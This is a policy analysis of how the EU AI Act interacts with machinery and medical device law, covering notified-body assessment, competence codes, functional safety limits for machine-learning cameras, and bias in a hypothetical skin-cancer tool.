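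### When manufacturers check their own products

An AI system remains high-risk when its manufacturer follows harmonised standards instead of hiring a notified body. The original Act left this unclear because Article 6(1) covers only products that require an outside assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) resolved the doubt by pointing to Article 43(3), which sets conditions for makers of high-risk products who rely on standards in this way. Those conditions would never apply if relying on standards took the product out of the high-risk class. The amended Article 43(3) supports this reading.

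Suppose a ride-on toy car has a camera that stops it before it hits a wall. The camera is high-risk even if the manufacturer follows the toy standards, but that does not by itself require an outside assessor. The manufacturer may still do its own assessment once it can also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The company cannot use this route until the missing AI standards or specifications exist. After that, it could sell the toy without anyone outside the company having looked at the camera's training data.

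Sector law sometimes waives outside assessment even for dangerous products. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no notified body whatever their risk class. They call it "a highly problematic regulatory gap" that AI safety components in these devices therefore escape high-risk status.

### What an outside assessor can examine

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, mapped the assessment procedures for every product category in Section A. Many procedures examine the product but not the manufacturer's quality management system. They argue that this is a weakness for learned systems, because a single inspection cannot show how a system will behave if it keeps learning or if nobody can trace how it reaches its results. The assessor also needs to know how the company notices and corrects changes in behaviour.

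The Commission's 2025 proposal would have required an audit of the quality system but dropped the rules on examining the AI system's technical file. The researchers warned that some manufacturers could then pass without anyone assessing the AI system itself. The legislators avoided this by requiring both. Under the parts of Annex VII that now apply, a notified body that assesses a lift's door camera:

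- audits the quality system, and returns later to check that the company still follows it
- examines the technical file, with access to the training and test data where relevant
- can demand more tests, and must run its own if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory
- can examine the trained model, including its parameters, if all other reasonable means have failed to settle whether it complies

If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the model before applying for a new assessment. These powers are considerable, but only useful to an assessor with the right skills. For example, an assessor who receives 200,000 images of lift doorways has to think to check how many show wheelchair users.

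### How far must a notified body look?

The leading case on this question concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which Elisabeth Schmitt received in Germany in 2008. Two years later the French authorities found that the company had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Schmitt had the implants removed, and the manufacturer became insolvent. She sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that the manufacturer had appointed to audit its quality system, for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the manufacturer was not using approved silicone.

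The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) reports that, under the medical devices directive of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judges also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from one. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, observed that this sent the question of liability "firmly back to the national courts".

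Switching the model in a learned system would be like switching the silicone. A lift manufacturer could get approval for one model for its camera and then install a cheaper one that misses more people. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change is substantial. The repeat audits under Annex VII make the switch harder to hide than it was under the old directive. Even so, an auditor who reads only the company's procedures could miss it, as TÜV Rheinland missed the silicone. Comparing the software in an installed lift with the approved version would catch it.

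*Schmitt* also makes it important to decide what counts as evidence of a problem. A report that a door closed on a passenger is obvious evidence, but a notified body might not recognise a slow fall in the detection rate as a warning unless its staff understood how models fail.

### The interim power and its deadline

A notified body that has assessed lifts for decades may never have assessed a learned system. The European Union's amending regulation still lets bodies notified under a Section A law assess whether systems meet the AI Act's requirements, provided that the authorities checked the bodies' compliance with four paragraphs of Article 31 during the sector's notification procedure.

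To be independent, a body that assesses a learned system must have no stake in the manufacturer or its competitors, and must not help to design the systems it assesses or sell advice about them. To be competent, it needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data behind them and the AI Act's requirements, and enough expertise of its own to judge work that it contracts out. Many of these bodies received their notification before the AI Act existed, so they will presumably need a further check to show that they qualify.

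Bodies that use the interim power must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the high-risk rules for products start. On that reading, it covers only early assessments for manufacturers that want to be ready. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body still waiting for a decision in August 2028 could argue that it may continue using it. That would be the stronger legal argument because recitals are not binding, but a manufacturer might not want to risk its certificate on it.

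The legislators tried to shorten the queue for designation. A body can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a Section A law, if that law provides for a single application. One AI Act designation then covers all the Section A laws under which the body is designated.

In its comments on the 2026 reform, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, still predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices. It said that authorities could start designating bodies only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess the devices.

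### Codes for types of AI

Under the AI Act's new Annex XIV, a body applies to be designated for particular codes and may assess only the types of AI those codes cover.

| Group | What the codes cover |
|---|---|
| Products | One code for each of the 11 laws left in Section A |
| Biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation of people, emotion recognition |
| Symbolic AI | Expert and knowledge-based systems, search and optimisation |
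| Machine learning | Structured data; signals and audio; text; images and video; systems that learn from their environment |
| Generative AI | All generative systems, including those built on general-purpose models |
| Emerging AI | Technologies that no other code covers, including agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision |

A body would need both the code for lift law and the code for images and video to assess the lift camera. This prevents a firm whose only AI experience is with spreadsheets of sensor readings from approving a vision system. But the technology codes are so broad that experience with X-ray images counts towards the same code as experience with doorways, although the two kinds of system fail in different ways.

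Agentic systems are harder to classify. Many run on general-purpose models, so the generative code covers them, and the emerging code is only for systems that no other code covers. An authority could therefore accept an assessor for agents based on the assessor's experience with chatbots, which plan and act far less. The Commission could create a separate code for agents by delegated act.

### How much do the assessors know about AI?

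As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of the product assessors that have applied for AI designation, or an audit of their AI skills. The available evidence comes mostly from the medical device sector, and it concerns intentions and hiring.

In 2025, only 20 of the 44 notified bodies in Team-NB wanted designation under the AI Act, according to a Philips manager on a conference panel covered in *Euro Convergence*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. He expected the field to consolidate, which worries manufacturers because they would rather keep the notified body they already work with. Interest may have grown since legislators settled the rules, but the later deadline may also have reduced it.

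Large bodies have been preparing for years. On the same panel, Sarah Mathew of the British certifier BSI said it had been recruiting AI experts and building its capacity to audit algorithms since March 2021. TÜV SÜD, a German certifier, hires software and AI specialists and then trains them in medical devices. Mathew complained that "everyone is struggling" to find data scientists and machine learning experts, whom other industries also want and can pay more.

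The shortage seems to be of specialists who can examine a trained model, not of assessors in general. Certificates under the two EU regulations on medical devices doubled from 2,780 in 2022 to 5,627 in 2023, but *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that growth slowed in 2025 and that notified bodies cut staff because they had less work.

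Deadlines may become a separate pressure on assessors. According to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*, medical device notified bodies will have to meet new time limits from 25 February 2027, such as issuing a renewed certificate within 20 days of the final review. Because Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the ordinary assessment, the AI specialists will presumably have to meet the same deadlines.

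There is even less evidence about the inspectors who check products after sale. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit at the Commission's AI Office had 36 staff, but the office polices general-purpose models and some systems built on them. The amended Article 75 excludes AI systems in Annex I products from the office's exclusive powers, so a national inspector who suspects a problem with a lift camera cannot simply pass the case to Brussels. Germany plans to concentrate AI market surveillance in its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the plan in its press release *KI-MIG* and called for the authority to build capacity quickly. Pooling experts would help with lifts only if they also worked for the authorities that inspect lifts.

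Regulators could test competence directly by sending several notified bodies the same camera system with a hidden flaw, such as training images with no wheelchair users, and seeing which of them found it. Testing laboratories already compare their results with one another under ISO/IEC 17025. Regular surveys could supply the numbers on staff. Gesundheit Österreich (2026), Austria's public health institute, has surveyed notified bodies for medical devices since 2023, and all 39 answered the first round.

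### What the testing industry and manufacturers want

Testing companies earn money from assessments, so it is unsurprising that they want more of them. In a comment on the reform of medical device law on 3 December 2026, the TÜV-Verband, whose members include TÜV Rheinland, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies worldwide, has the same commercial interest.

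The TÜV-Verband's interest does not make its argument wrong. It was among the first to object that the AI Act copies risk classes from sector laws whose drafters had not considered AI, and Jacobs and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Jacobs and colleagues are not wholly detached either, since accreditation bodies vouch for the competence of assessors, but their case rests on a comparison of legal texts that anyone can repeat.

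Team-NB's interest is more mixed, because strict rules on staff raise its members' costs. In a submission to the Commission, Team-NB (2025) questioned how detailed the qualification requirements had to be to protect safety and rights. According to Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, it also proposed relying on the existing system for appointing notified bodies, which already certify AI products under official supervision, and asked officials to consider compensation for rising costs. Relying on the existing system would avoid duplicated work, but it would also make things easier for firms already in the market. It assumes that their experience with AI products has been good enough, which is in doubt.

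Manufacturers want a lighter process. *Experts look for relief from EU AI Act for medtech industry* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a panel that feared the Act's burden would keep some developers out of the EU market. A year later, speakers at another conference still called for a more streamlined framework (RAPS, *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*). But manufacturers that need a certificate also want enough qualified assessors to issue it on time. Relaxing the competence rules would shorten the queue but make the certificate less reliable.

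### More expertise or a second designation?

If a product stays under the AI Act, the sector's own notified body still assesses it under Article 43(3), but that body then needs AI designation. Team-NB thinks the content of the assessment would have been the same if medical devices had moved to Section B, because the move would have transferred the AI requirements into medical device law.

The conditions for assessors would not have moved with them automatically. The AI Act's rules on notified bodies no longer apply to machinery, so the body that examines the forklift's camera needs neither AI designation nor the code for images and video. The Commission cannot restore these conditions through delegated acts, because those acts can only add to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which sets requirements for machines, not assessors. Machinery law does require notified bodies to employ people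 with suitable technical knowledge, but national authorities could differ on whether that includes machine learning.

The general law adds a check on assessors' knowledge of AI, but it requires them to obtain a second designation. If the 2025 figures still hold, fewer than half of Team-NB's members are willing to do so. Those that do may be better at assessing AI, but smaller manufacturers could wait longest for their assessments.

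Legislators could keep the check on AI competence without requiring a second application. The interim rule already lets authorities verify that competence within a sector's own notification procedure. If another sector moved to Section B, its law could adopt the competence conditions in Article 31 and the technology codes in Annex XIV. A notified body would then apply only once, but it would still have to hire a data scientist.

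## Does machinery law protect people as well as the AI Act would?

The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, but machinery law already had some rules on machine-learning systems. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires outside assessment of some safety systems based on machine learning and limits what they may do. Several of these rules apply only to systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, so how well they protect a warehouse worker depends on what that phrase covers.

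### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that a notified body must examine even if the manufacturer has followed every harmonised standard. Two entries concern machine learning. One covers safety components that are sold separately and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the other covers machines with such a system built in. For a machine, the notified body examines only the learned system, not the mast or the brakes.

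The regulation does not define the phrase. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asked whether it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that adapt during training and then stay fixed. The great majority of AI systems in use, including the forklift's camera, are of the second kind.

The wording favours the narrower reading. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise over a machine's life from its "intended evolution", and to prevent the machine from making dangerous changes to its own settings while it learns. A frozen model makes no such changes. The purpose of the list, however, favours the wider reading. Article 6(7) puts a seriously risky product in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or it is unclear how to assess the product's risks, and both are true of a frozen vision model. Updates also make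 it harder to distinguish frozen models from learning ones. If the supplier retrains the camera on customers' images every few months and sends the new version to every truck, the camera's behaviour changes in use even though no truck learns by itself.

The answer affects both who checks the camera and which requirements it must meet. If the phrase excludes frozen models, a forklift with a built-in camera is not on the Annex I list, and the manufacturer assesses the whole truck itself. Article 6(1) of the AI Act would then not class the camera as high-risk, because no law would require a third-party assessment. The AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law would not apply either, because legislators limited them to high-risk systems. But if the manufacturer bought the same camera from a supplier, it would be a separate product, listed in Part B as a device for detecting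 people, and it would be high-risk, so two identical trucks could have different legal safeguards.

The Commission has two ways to remove this anomaly. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), an editorial group is writing a guide to the regulation that covers AI among other topics, but the guide will not be binding. The Commission can also add, move or withdraw entries in Annex I by delegated act, which would also change the high-risk class.

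### Existing requirements for control systems

Annex III requires every control system to withstand normal stresses, outside influences and foreseeable attacks. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption. A self-evolving system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

Some of these rules are stricter than anything in the AI Act. For example, "Errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations" allows no error rate at all. If a missed person counts as an error in the logic, no camera based on machine learning could comply. The regulation's general principles soften this by accepting that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective and requiring it to come as close as possible. A manufacturer whose camera misses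 1 person in 1,000 could argue that no better camera exists. The manufacturer would not have to tell buyers that figure, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions.

Another rule requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". That rule does not help when the camera misses a worker in a white suit, because the truck has no fault to detect.

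### Failure rates for brakes and for cameras

The rule on stop commands comes from functional safety, the engineering methods for showing that a protective function will work when needed. The main standard for machinery is ISO 13849-1. Under it, the designer first considers how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. A forklift can kill, and people cross its path all day, but they can often step aside, so the required performance level is d, the second highest of five.

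| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average operating time before one failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

The designer then calculates the rate from data on the parts. Suppose the braking circuit depends on a relay that fails dangerously once in 100 years of continuous operation, or 876,000 hours. That is about 1.1 failures per million hours, which reaches only level c. Adding a second relay and an automatic check that the two agree can bring the circuit to level d, because the circuit would then fail dangerously only if both relays failed before the check caught either failure. At the highest failure rate that level d allows,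 a fleet of 40 trucks that each run 2,000 hours a year would have about one dangerous failure every 12 years.

The method works because parts wear out more or less at random, at a rate that depends little on who is standing in front of the truck. The camera's error rate does depend on who is there. Suppose ten people in white suits cross the truck's path in each eight-hour shift at the cold store, and the camera misses 12% of them. It then misses 0.15 people an hour, which is 150,000 times the limit for level d. The same camera might miss almost nobody in the bright warehouse where its developers took their images, so no single hourly rate describes it.

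Duplication doesn't help much either. Two cameras running the same model will both miss a person in a white suit, whereas two relays seldom fail in the same minute. A second model trained on the same images may well miss the person too.

Functional safety standards address design errors, which engineers call systematic failures, through disciplined development instead of a failure rate. Programmers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test each one. But nobody can completely specify what a person looks like, and engineers cannot match each of a model's millions of parameters to a requirement. Nor can a manufacturer realistically run the camera for the millions of hours needed to prove a failure rate like that of level d. At every safety level except the lowest, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, advises against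 using AI to correct faults.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC tried to connect the two fields in ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. As a technical report, it describes methods but does not set requirements. It classifies an AI system by what it does in the machine and by how well engineers can show that its technology is safe.

Usage level A covers AI that is part of the safety function, and level B covers AI used only in development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still place more demands on it, such as route-planning software that sends trucks through busier aisles. Level D covers AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect safety. The technology itself falls into three classes. Existing functional safety standards can handle Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers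 can identify, while no known methods are enough for Class III. A camera trained to recognise people belongs in Class II at best.

The forklift's manufacturer can therefore fit a conventional laser scanner that meets level d and stops the truck for any solid object, and use the camera only to add stops. If the camera misses the white suit, the scanner still detects the worker's legs. But the scanner also stops the truck for pallets, and customers buy cameras partly to avoid such stops. If the manufacturer lets the camera overrule the scanner whenever it identifies an object as a pallet, the camera becomes part of the safety function again and returns to usage level A.

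ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor project, is meant to turn the report's approach into requirements, with further parts for guidance and worked examples. Notified bodies would then have firmer criteria to check against. Complying with either document does not create a presumption of conformity under machinery law, because the Commission has not cited either in the Official Journal.

### What the Commission must add by August 2028

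The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union asked the Commission for delegated acts that must bring Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by two more, so the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers would need the text well before then to redesign a truck.

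As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft. Its machinery expert group, which advises on delegated acts, met in April, before the legislators had agreed on the transfer. The group planned to meet again on 22 October.

Annex III contains rules on design and construction, which the manufacturer must meet when it places the machine on the market. Rules on data quality and accuracy fit that model, but monitoring after sale doesn't, because it continues for years. If the Commission simply copied Article 72 into Annex III, an inspector might have trouble enforcing it against a manufacturer whose truck complied on the day of sale. The Commission could partly avoid the problem by writing design rules that make monitoring possible, for example by requiring the truck to record near misses in a form that the manufacturer can retrieve.

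Machinery law could turn out stricter than the AI Act for models already on sale. Article 111 of the AI Act lets a manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start keep selling the same type unchanged, but this exemption covers only the AI Act's own rules. Unless the Commission writes a similar exemption into the delegated act, every forklift placed on the market after August 2028 would presumably have to meet the new requirements, including models launched in 2027.

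### Borrowed standards under Article 20(10)

Until machinery law has its own standards on high-risk AI, Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers use those written for the AI Act. A system that meets them is presumed to meet the high-risk AI requirements in the regulation's Annex III. For now the provision has little effect, because Annex III has no requirements specific to high-risk AI until the delegated act applies, and the only AI Act standard cited so far covers quality management.

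Machinery law may also help manufacturers less than they expect as more standards are published. A supplier that sells a person-detecting camera separately can avoid assessment by a notified body only if it follows standards "specific to that category" that cover all the relevant requirements. A general AI standard on accuracy is not specific to protective devices, so on that wording the supplier would still need a notified body.

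It is also unclear when the presumption ends. It lasts "until" the Commission cites machinery standards on high-risk AI, but the legislators did not say whether one standard is enough. If it is, a machinery standard that covers only logging could end the presumption that manufacturers had been relying on for training data.

Existing machinery standards will not fill the gap. Experts have been checking about 670 of them against the new regulation. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), an account of the April meeting by the association of construction equipment manufacturers, reports that the European Commission will cite standards that have gaps on subjects such as AI, but with restrictions. A forklift manufacturer could therefore keep its presumption of conformity for the mast and the brakes but would have to prove the camera's safety another way. The Commission also told the group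 that older type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire, but that a machine may need a supplementary certificate covering AI safety.

### The forklift under both laws

The table compares the AI Act's rules with the Machinery Regulation, assuming the camera is high-risk. The middle column describes the law from January 2027, and the last column shows what the delegated act has to add. A "No" in both columns means machinery law will not cover that rule.

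| AI Act rule | Covered now? | Covered once the delegated act applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | For injuries, yes; for rights, no | Yes for injuries; doubtful for rights |
| Article 10, training data | Barely: the technical file must describe the data where sensors control safety, but no rule sets their quality | Yes, at least where poor data could injure someone |
| Article 11, technical file | Mostly, and authorities can ask for source code | Yes |
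| Articles 12 and 19, logs | Partly | Yes |
| Article 13, instructions | Mostly, but without the camera's accuracy | Yes |
| Article 14, human oversight | Partly: the driver can stop the truck, but need not be able to tell that the camera is missing people | Yes |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Robustness and security, largely; accuracy, no | Yes |
| Article 17, quality management | Only a general duty to keep series production in conformity, unless the manufacturer chooses full quality assurance | Yes |
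| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Partly: sample tests and a register of complaints where appropriate | Yes, if the drafters can fit it into Annex III |
| Article 73, incident reports | Partly: the manufacturer must warn authorities if a truck that breaks the rules is dangerous | Yes |
| Article 26, deployer's duties | No | No |
| Article 77, access for rights authorities | No | No |

The existing reporting rules show why "partly" can matter. Under machinery law, the manufacturer must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that a truck does not conform and presents a risk. After an accident, it could conclude that the camera met every requirement but encountered an unusual case, and so report nothing. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident once it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident,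 even if the system met every requirement.

### Duties of the warehouse operator

The delegated act cannot restore the deployer's duties, because Annex III binds manufacturers. The Commission could require the manufacturer to explain in the instructions how to supervise the camera, but it could not make the warehouse operator follow them.

EU workplace law fills part of the gap. Under the 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers must assess risks and consult workers or their representatives when they introduce new technology. The 2009 directive on work equipment requires them to provide suitable equipment and train the people who use it. A warehouse that bought the forklift for its cold store without checking whether the camera worked in mist would probably breach these rules. But neither directive requires the warehouse to keep the camera's logs, or to suspend use and tell the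 manufacturer when the camera seems dangerous. Without a duty to report, a manufacturer might not learn about the white suits until someone is injured.

The transfer also exempts the forklift's camera, but not the warehouse's lower-risk AI systems, from Article 4 of the AI Act. That article, which legislators softened in 2026, requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff.

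National governments could repair much of this. Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as the rules don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. A country could oblige warehouses to keep camera logs for six months and show them to safety representatives. Protection would then vary from one country to the next.

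### Fundamental rights

A camera that misses wheelchair users more often than other people is also a safety problem, so a health and safety requirement can deal with it. The rights most at risk are those that a biased system can infringe without injuring anyone.

A second camera in the cab might monitor the driver's eyes and stop the truck when the driver appears to be falling asleep. If it wrongly stopped drivers with a drooping eyelid five times as often as their colleagues, each unnecessary stop might be safe, but those drivers would move fewer pallets and might lose shifts. Article 10 of the AI Act would require the provider to check for such bias. The Commission's mandate for machinery is to add "health and safety requirements", though it must also take into account the AI Act's objectives, which include fundamental rights. The Commission could argue from those objectives that Annex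 III should include a check for discrimination, but a manufacturer could challenge a rule unrelated to safety.

The forklift's cameras would not have needed a fundamental rights assessment under the AI Act even if machinery had stayed in Section A, so moving it does not remove that protection here. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but only for the uses in Annex III, such as decisions on credit or public benefits.

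### The unions' objection and the machine builders' reply

Trade unions have made the strongest objections to the transfer. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the transfer leaves such safeguards unsettled until 2028, that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that borrowed standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

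The last point is right. Article 20(10), for example, offers an easier way to prove compliance with requirements that do not yet exist. The complaint about the interim is weaker. Had machinery stayed in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk rules would not have applied to the forklift until 2 August 2028 either, because the same regulation postponed them for every product. Workers lose protection during the interim because of that postponement, which the unions could fairly criticise separately. The transfer itself will reduce workers' protection only if the delegated act comes late or omits safeguards, so Ståhl and Romani's most useful demand is for a clear timetable and public milestones.

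They also go too far in writing that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Its rules on self-evolving systems are such obligations, although they do not cover bias or data quality. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing essential requirements still apply in full in the meantime. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to assess AI risks against current technical standards even without harmonised ones, partly to avoid liability.

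Machine builders argue for the transfer on the grounds that one rulebook is easier to apply correctly than two. That could improve safety as well as cut costs. A truck's top speed, braking distance and camera detection rate affect one another. For example, a slower truck gives the camera more images in which to notice a person. If one team assesses the camera under the AI Act while another assesses the brakes under machinery law, the second team may assume that the camera always works. A single risk assessment makes that assumption harder to overlook. But the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine the two assessments, so this argument supports merging the procedures more than it supports displacing the Act.

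The industry has at times sought to delay parts of the single rulebook. By November 2025 four European associations, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment, had asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the Machinery Regulation's entries on self-evolving systems, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. They said nobody had settled what the entries meant. ETUC opposed the delay, arguing that involving a notified body was crucial to the machines' safety. The associations dropped the request from a revised paper in March 2026 without giving a reason, and the entries will apply from 20 January 2027. Unless the Commission's guide appears before then, each manufacturer will have to decide for itself whether a frozen model needs a notified body.

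## Does medical device law protect patients as well as the AI Act would?

Medical devices stayed in Section A when legislators moved machinery to Section B in July 2026, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to them directly from August 2028. That may change before then, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. Parliament and the Council are still working on the proposal. Device law has a better claim to replace the AI Act than machinery law does, because it requires manufacturers to show with clinical evidence that a product works on patients. But it contains little about how developers train a model.

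Suppose a company sells software that helps family doctors check moles for skin cancer. The doctor photographs a mole, and the software recommends either a referral to a dermatologist or no further action. The company trained the model on labelled photographs and froze it before sale.

### What device law requires of the mole checker

The Medical Devices Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. A parallel regulation, (EU) 2017/746, covers laboratory tests and raises mostly the same questions.

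The company first works out the mole checker's risk class, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed melanoma can kill, which points to class III. The company might argue for IIb because the software only helps a doctor decide whom to refer. Either class requires a notified body's involvement, so the mole checker is also a high-risk system under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

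The company then carries out a clinical evaluation. It needs evidence that the features the software detects are linked to skin cancer, that the software processes photographs accurately, and that the results are useful for the patients it is sold for. For class III devices, this normally requires a clinical investigation, a study on patients.

Annex I of the regulation also requires the company to follow the state of the art in software development, risk management, information security and testing, and to design the software for "repeatability, reliability and performance". A frozen model easily meets the repeatability requirement because it gives the same answer to the same photograph every time, even when the answer is wrong.

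Once the software is on sale, the company must collect data on how it performs, write periodic safety reports and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. If it retrains a class III model in a way that could affect safety or performance, the notified body must first approve the new version.

### What the AI Act adds

The most useful comparison of the two laws is MDCG 2025-6, guidance written jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), in which national regulators sit, and the AI Board, its equivalent under the AI Act. MDCG 2025-6 concludes that both laws apply side by side, because the device rules "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". The guidance isn't binding, and the dates it gives predate the 2026 postponement.

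| Subject | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clinical data must be reliable and represent the intended patients | Article 10 also covers the data used to train and tune the model |
| Bias | No explicit rule | The provider must look for bias, prevent it and reduce it |
| Records | Identifies each product and follows it through the supply chain | The system must log its own operation |
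| Human oversight | Safe design, alarms, instructions and training | Article 14, plus duties for the clinic under Article 26 |
| Effect on patients | The manufacturer must show that benefits outweigh risks | No clinical evaluation |

A device can pass a sound clinical study and still be biased against some patients. Suppose the company tests the mole checker on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma, and 4 of those 100 have dark skin. The software detects 93 of the 96 melanomas on lighter skin and 2 of the 4 on dark skin. Its overall detection rate is 95%, which may be good enough for a certificate. The rate on dark skin is 50%, but with only four cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. A study whose participants perfectly represent the company's customers may therefore still provide almost no evidence of how well the software works on dark skin.

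Article 10 would require the company to check its training photographs for this kind of imbalance and act on what it found. MDCG partly reads the same duty into device law by listing age, sex, ethnicity and medical condition among the characteristics that training and test data should cover. A notified body could use that list to ask for more cases on dark skin, but a company that refused could point out that the Medical Devices Regulation never mentions training data.

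Logs matter because diagnostic errors are often discovered late. If the software clears a patient in March and another clinic finds a melanoma a year later, an investigator needs to know which version the doctor used, what it recommended and whether the photograph was sharp. Under device law, the investigator can establish which version the company supplied, but the company doesn't have to build software that records the rest. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs, though a company could dispute whether they must include the photograph.

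The two laws differ on human oversight partly in who has the duty. Device law focuses on the "user", the doctor or patient who handles the product. The AI Act's "deployer" is usually the clinic or hospital, and regulators warn against treating the two terms as equivalent. Under the AI Act, a hospital that deploys the mole checker must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor its performance and keep its logs. Manufacturers must also help those people resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Device law addresses automation bias only through its general rules on errors in use.

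General rules on human oversight can also go wrong in medicine. The regulators considered a highly autonomous surgical robot and wrote that its software should not let a human intervene at critical points if that would leave the patient at risk. A stop button is a sensible default for a forklift, but pressing one halfway through an operation could be dangerous, and only people who know surgery can judge when it would be.

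The AI Act already gives way to device law on incident reports. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, because device law covers deaths and injuries. If the mole checker systematically sent patients from one ethnic group to the back of the queue without harming their health, only the AI Act would require a report.

### Where device law is stronger

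A provider could satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act by testing the mole checker on an archive of good photographs. Device law requires evidence of what happens to patients. Doctors in a busy practice may take blurred pictures, or trust the software so much that they refer twice as many people without finding any more cancers. A clinical study can reveal both problems, which a test on archived images would miss.

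Under the clause-by-clause comparison that Article 2(13) seems to require, device law would get no credit for requiring clinical evidence, because the AI Act has no equivalent clause. Still, a clinical study is a poor substitute for Article 10 when a patient group is small, as the example of the four patients with dark skin shows.

Outside checks are also more common than for machinery, since every diagnostic tool above class I needs a notified body. But for classes IIa and IIb, the notified body examines the technical files for only a sample of a manufacturer's devices before issuing a certificate, at least one per category in class IIa and one per narrower group in class IIb. MDCG confirmed that the same sampling applies to the AI Act's requirements. If a company sold five class IIa image-reading tools in one category, its notified body might examine the training data of only one before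 all five went on sale.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission's proposal, COM(2025) 1023, reached national governments through the Council of the EU on 18 December 2025. It would move both device regulations to Section B. The Commission's stated reason was that applying them in parallel with the AI Act "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation".

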